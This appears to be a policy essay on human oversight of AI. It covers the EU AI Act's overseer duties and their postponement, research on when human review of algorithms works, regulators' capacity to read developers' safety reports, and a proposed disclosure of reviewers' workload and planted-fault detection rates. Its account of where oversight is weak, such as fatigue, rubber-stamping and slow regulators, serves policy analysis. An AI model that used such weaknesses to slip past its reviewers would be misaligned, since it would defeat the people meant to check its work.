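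A proof checker can't verify Anthropic's conclusion that a model's alignment risk is "very low", because nobody has defined that risk exactly. Proofs are better suited to the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that keeps an AI agent from opening files outside its own folder. With such a proof, a reviewer could spend a few minutes on the proved statement about file access and the rest of the hour on what the agent does with the files it may open.

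## Do laws give overseers the time and competence they need?

The European Union's AI Act requires deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to appoint competent overseers, but it doesn't limit how much work those overseers get. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of where people use these systems. The requirement usually doesn't cover a programmer who approves a coding agent's commands.

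### What the AI Act says about overseers

The act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Deployers must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

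Neither article specifies how long an overseer should spend on each decision or how many decisions one person may handle. The only staffing number is for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but both could do so at a glance. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for police and border control.

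A lawyer could argue that the act implicitly requires overseers to have enough time. Someone with five seconds per loan application can hardly "duly monitor" a system, and time may count as "necessary support". But Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organize its own resources, which an employer could cite to defend a heavy workload. Courts or technical standards will have to settle this.

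*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the law for focusing on providers and neglecting the context in which people work as a cause of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides whether each reviewer handles 400 cases a day. The duty is also hard to enforce because awareness is much harder for an inspector to measure than caseload.

Official guidance doesn't fill the gap. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. It also says that high volume often makes this impossible. One of its examples is a system that proposes welfare payments. An official could follow the recommendation by validating 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour day, but would have only about 29 seconds for each.

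These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028. Lawmakers blamed delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. If a type of system was on the market before the cutoff, companies can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as they don't significantly change its design.

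The same regulation weakened a broader duty that already applies. Companies that provide or deploy any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to "take measures to support" that knowledge but don't have to guarantee any particular level. So until December 2027, the act will require most deployers to help their staff learn about AI but not to appoint competent overseers.

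### Can a duty to oversee do harm?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can make people less safe. Green studied 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents about government algorithms, such as programs that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The policies depend on people catching an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the research Green reviewed found that they can't. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), seeing a risk score did not make people's decisions about defendants more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

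Green also argues that an ineffective check can be worse than none. If a law permits a questionable algorithm as long as a person reviews its decisions, an ineffective review makes the algorithm acceptable without making it safe. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision.

Suppose caseworkers make mistakes in 2% of benefit decisions and an algorithm makes them in 5%. A law lets the agency use the algorithm if caseworkers review its decisions, and they catch 40% of its mistakes. The error rate is then 3%, higher than when caseworkers decided alone, even though the agency has obeyed the law. Reviewers would have to catch more than 60% of the mistakes to bring it below 2%. But if the agency could already use the algorithm without review, requiring the same review would reduce errors from 5% to 3%. So whether Green is right about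 a particular rule depends on whether it permits an algorithm the agency couldn't otherwise use, and on the share of mistakes reviewers catch, which Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn against dismissing oversight before defining when it works, and they cite studies in which operators did catch a system's errors. In their view an overseer is effective only with all of the following:

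- **Causal power:** the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it
- **Epistemic access:** enough knowledge to recognize a risk and know how to reduce it
- **Self-control:** the ability to pay attention and carry out a decision
- **Fitting intentions:** wanting to reduce the risk

Time pressure can undermine overseers' power to intervene and their understanding of the situation. Exhaustion can undermine that understanding, as well as their self-control and their intention to do the job properly. A tired user at their fiftieth permission prompt can still block the command with the "deny" button, but may no longer know or care what the command does. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias but not exhaustion or motivation.

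Sterz and colleagues also regard the first three conditions as the requirements for moral responsibility. So an employer who gives a reviewer five seconds per case can't fairly blame the reviewer for missing a mistake that takes a minute to see. This supports Green's complaint about blame, even though Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about oversight.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as oversight. Green uses the term for a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also includes developers who look for patterns across many decisions and compliance officers who enforce the rules. A reviewer who misses most individual errors does less damage if someone else notices that errors are rising. The paper also lists available time among the things an organization has to provide.

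Green proposes keeping the reviewer but requiring an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that people can oversee it. The agency would run experiments with laypeople first and then with the staff who would do the job, and keep monitoring them afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology.

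This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which also controls the workload. The experiment is the weak point, because volunteers in a quiet room may catch faults that they would miss at the end of a busy week. The later monitoring is therefore at least as important as the first test. Green adds that even perfect reviewers could not justify some systems, such as police facial recognition.

### Who reads what developers send to governments?

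Laws on the most advanced AI set reporting deadlines for developers but require much less of the agencies that receive the reports. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to follow in January 2027.

| Body | What it receives | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Safety reports from developers that signed the EU's code of practice, and documents it requests | Four months to say whether it will act on a national authority's request |
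| California Office of Emergency Services | Reports of serious incidents, and summaries of developers' assessments of risks from using their own models | 15 days for a developer to report an incident, but none for the office to act on it |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Reports of safety incidents | 72 hours for a developer to report, and a yearly report from the department's new AI office |
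| US and UK testing institutes | Access to models, by agreement with developers | Whatever they agree with the developer |

The AI Office can take four months to say whether it will look into a national authority's complaint, which is a long time in this industry. If an authority had complained about a product built on Fable 5 on the day of the model's release in June, the Office could have waited until October to answer. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1. But stricter deadlines could backfire without more staff, since drug approvals bunched up just before the FDA's deadlines.

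In 2025 the European Commission reported that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI. Under the July regulation, the Commission should give the Office "adequate" resources and enough permanent experts, but the regulation doesn't specify how many. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in January 2026, and its American counterpart had far fewer. In California and New York, the same agencies also deal with wildfires and banks, so the number of staff who can assess a report about an AI model would be a better guide than total headcount.

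One specialist could probably keep up with the reading. If the six documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published this fall had all been as long as the Fable 5 card, reading them at half the average speed would have taken about 76 hours, or nine and a half working days. Checking them takes much more work. To test five models for four risks each, a regulator would need 20 tests like SecureBio's, which took 18 days.

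Developers can also waste a regulator's time. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training chapter on EU law, explains that authorities can demand documentation, data sets and sometimes the source code of high-risk systems. It warns companies that burying information in the documents can become a "resource drain" for the authority and may lead to sanctions.

Hiring may not be a lasting solution. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) treats a reviewing body's load as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs. If that load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed staff postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Naito would therefore limit how much enters review, using features that software can count, such as pages.

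The growth rate is an assumption, and the argument applies to bodies that accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices. The AI Office mostly hears from a small number of developers, so its workload depends largely on how often they release models. California's office is more exposed because the public can also report incidents, and AI makes reports easy to write.

### A one-page disclosure of oversight capacity

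Deployers could publish how much capacity their overseers have. The EU already makes large platforms report how many moderators they have and what qualifications those moderators hold, and the withdrawn US rule would have required similar reporting on auditors' workloads. For AI, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests indicators of whether human review works, including queue length, median review time and the share of planted faults that reviewers catch.

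An AI system's accuracy doesn't show how much human work the system needs. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes reporting the reliability, oversight burden and cost of people and AI working together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from this method in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's to reach the same reliability target. With 1,000 tasks a day and five minutes per review, the first system would need one more full-time reviewer than the second.

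The table shows what a disclosure could look like for an imaginary bank with ten people reviewing an AI system's loan decisions.

| Measure | Example | How the bank could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a person reviews | 30% | Count automatic approvals as reviewed | Compare with the system's logs |
| Items per reviewer per day | 120 (210 on the busiest day) | Bundle several decisions into one item | Define an item in the rules |
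| Minutes per item | Median 2.5, with one in ten under 20 seconds | Leave finished cases open on the screen | Count only active time |
| Qualifications | Eight of ten have two years' experience in lending | Hand out easy certificates | Test reviewers without the AI |
| Detection rate | 62 of 100 planted faults | Plant obvious faults or warn reviewers | Let an outsider choose and time the faults |
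| False alarms | 9 of 150 correct decisions rejected | Choose easy cases | Draw the cases at random |

The detection rate is the most valuable line because it directly measures what the others only suggest, but it would mean little without the false alarms. The share of decisions that people review is also essential, because a bank could give its reviewers more time per item by letting the software decide more cases alone.

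*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends comparing how often reviewers override a machine with how often it errs, on the grounds that someone who never overrides a fallible machine isn't reviewing. A lack of overrides is a fair warning sign over thousands of cases, but not over a hundred. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer has a 90% chance of finding nothing to override in the first 100.

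Most of these figures would take little work to collect, because review software can record times and numbers automatically. The planted faults would take the most work. If a specialist needs 30 minutes to write each one, 100 faults take 50 hours. Reviewing them takes about four more hours, and confirming that the 150 other decisions are correct takes about six. Four rounds a year would take roughly 240 hours. That is about 2% of the time that ten reviewers spend on cases if each does five hours a day for 220 days.

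A company with a single reviewer would spend 22% of its review time on the same tests. Smaller tests take less time but measure the detection rate much less precisely. Catching 12 of 20 faults is consistent with a true detection rate from 39% to 78%, while catching 62 of 100 narrows the range to 52% to 71%. Small deployers could share a set of faults written by the provider, though reviewers might then learn to recognize them.

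AESIA also recommends planting faults, but only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live work could have real consequences. But reviewers who know they are in a test are likely to be more careful. Anthropic avoided both problems in its permission experiment by changing only the text that testers saw. The bank's software could similarly withdraw a planted case after the reviewer's decision, before anyone receives a loan or a rejection letter.

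Paperwork can also bias reviewers. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests also requiring a written reason when reviewers agree with the system. At one minute per reason, each reviewer at the bank would spend two hours a day on this. The paper also suggests checking a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping, which would take far less time.

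If the law set a minimum detection rate, companies would have a strong reason to plant easy faults, so regulators should begin by collecting the figures and learning what good review looks like in each field. They could also publish data on their own work, for example how many reports they received, how many specialists examined them and how many days developers waited for an answer.
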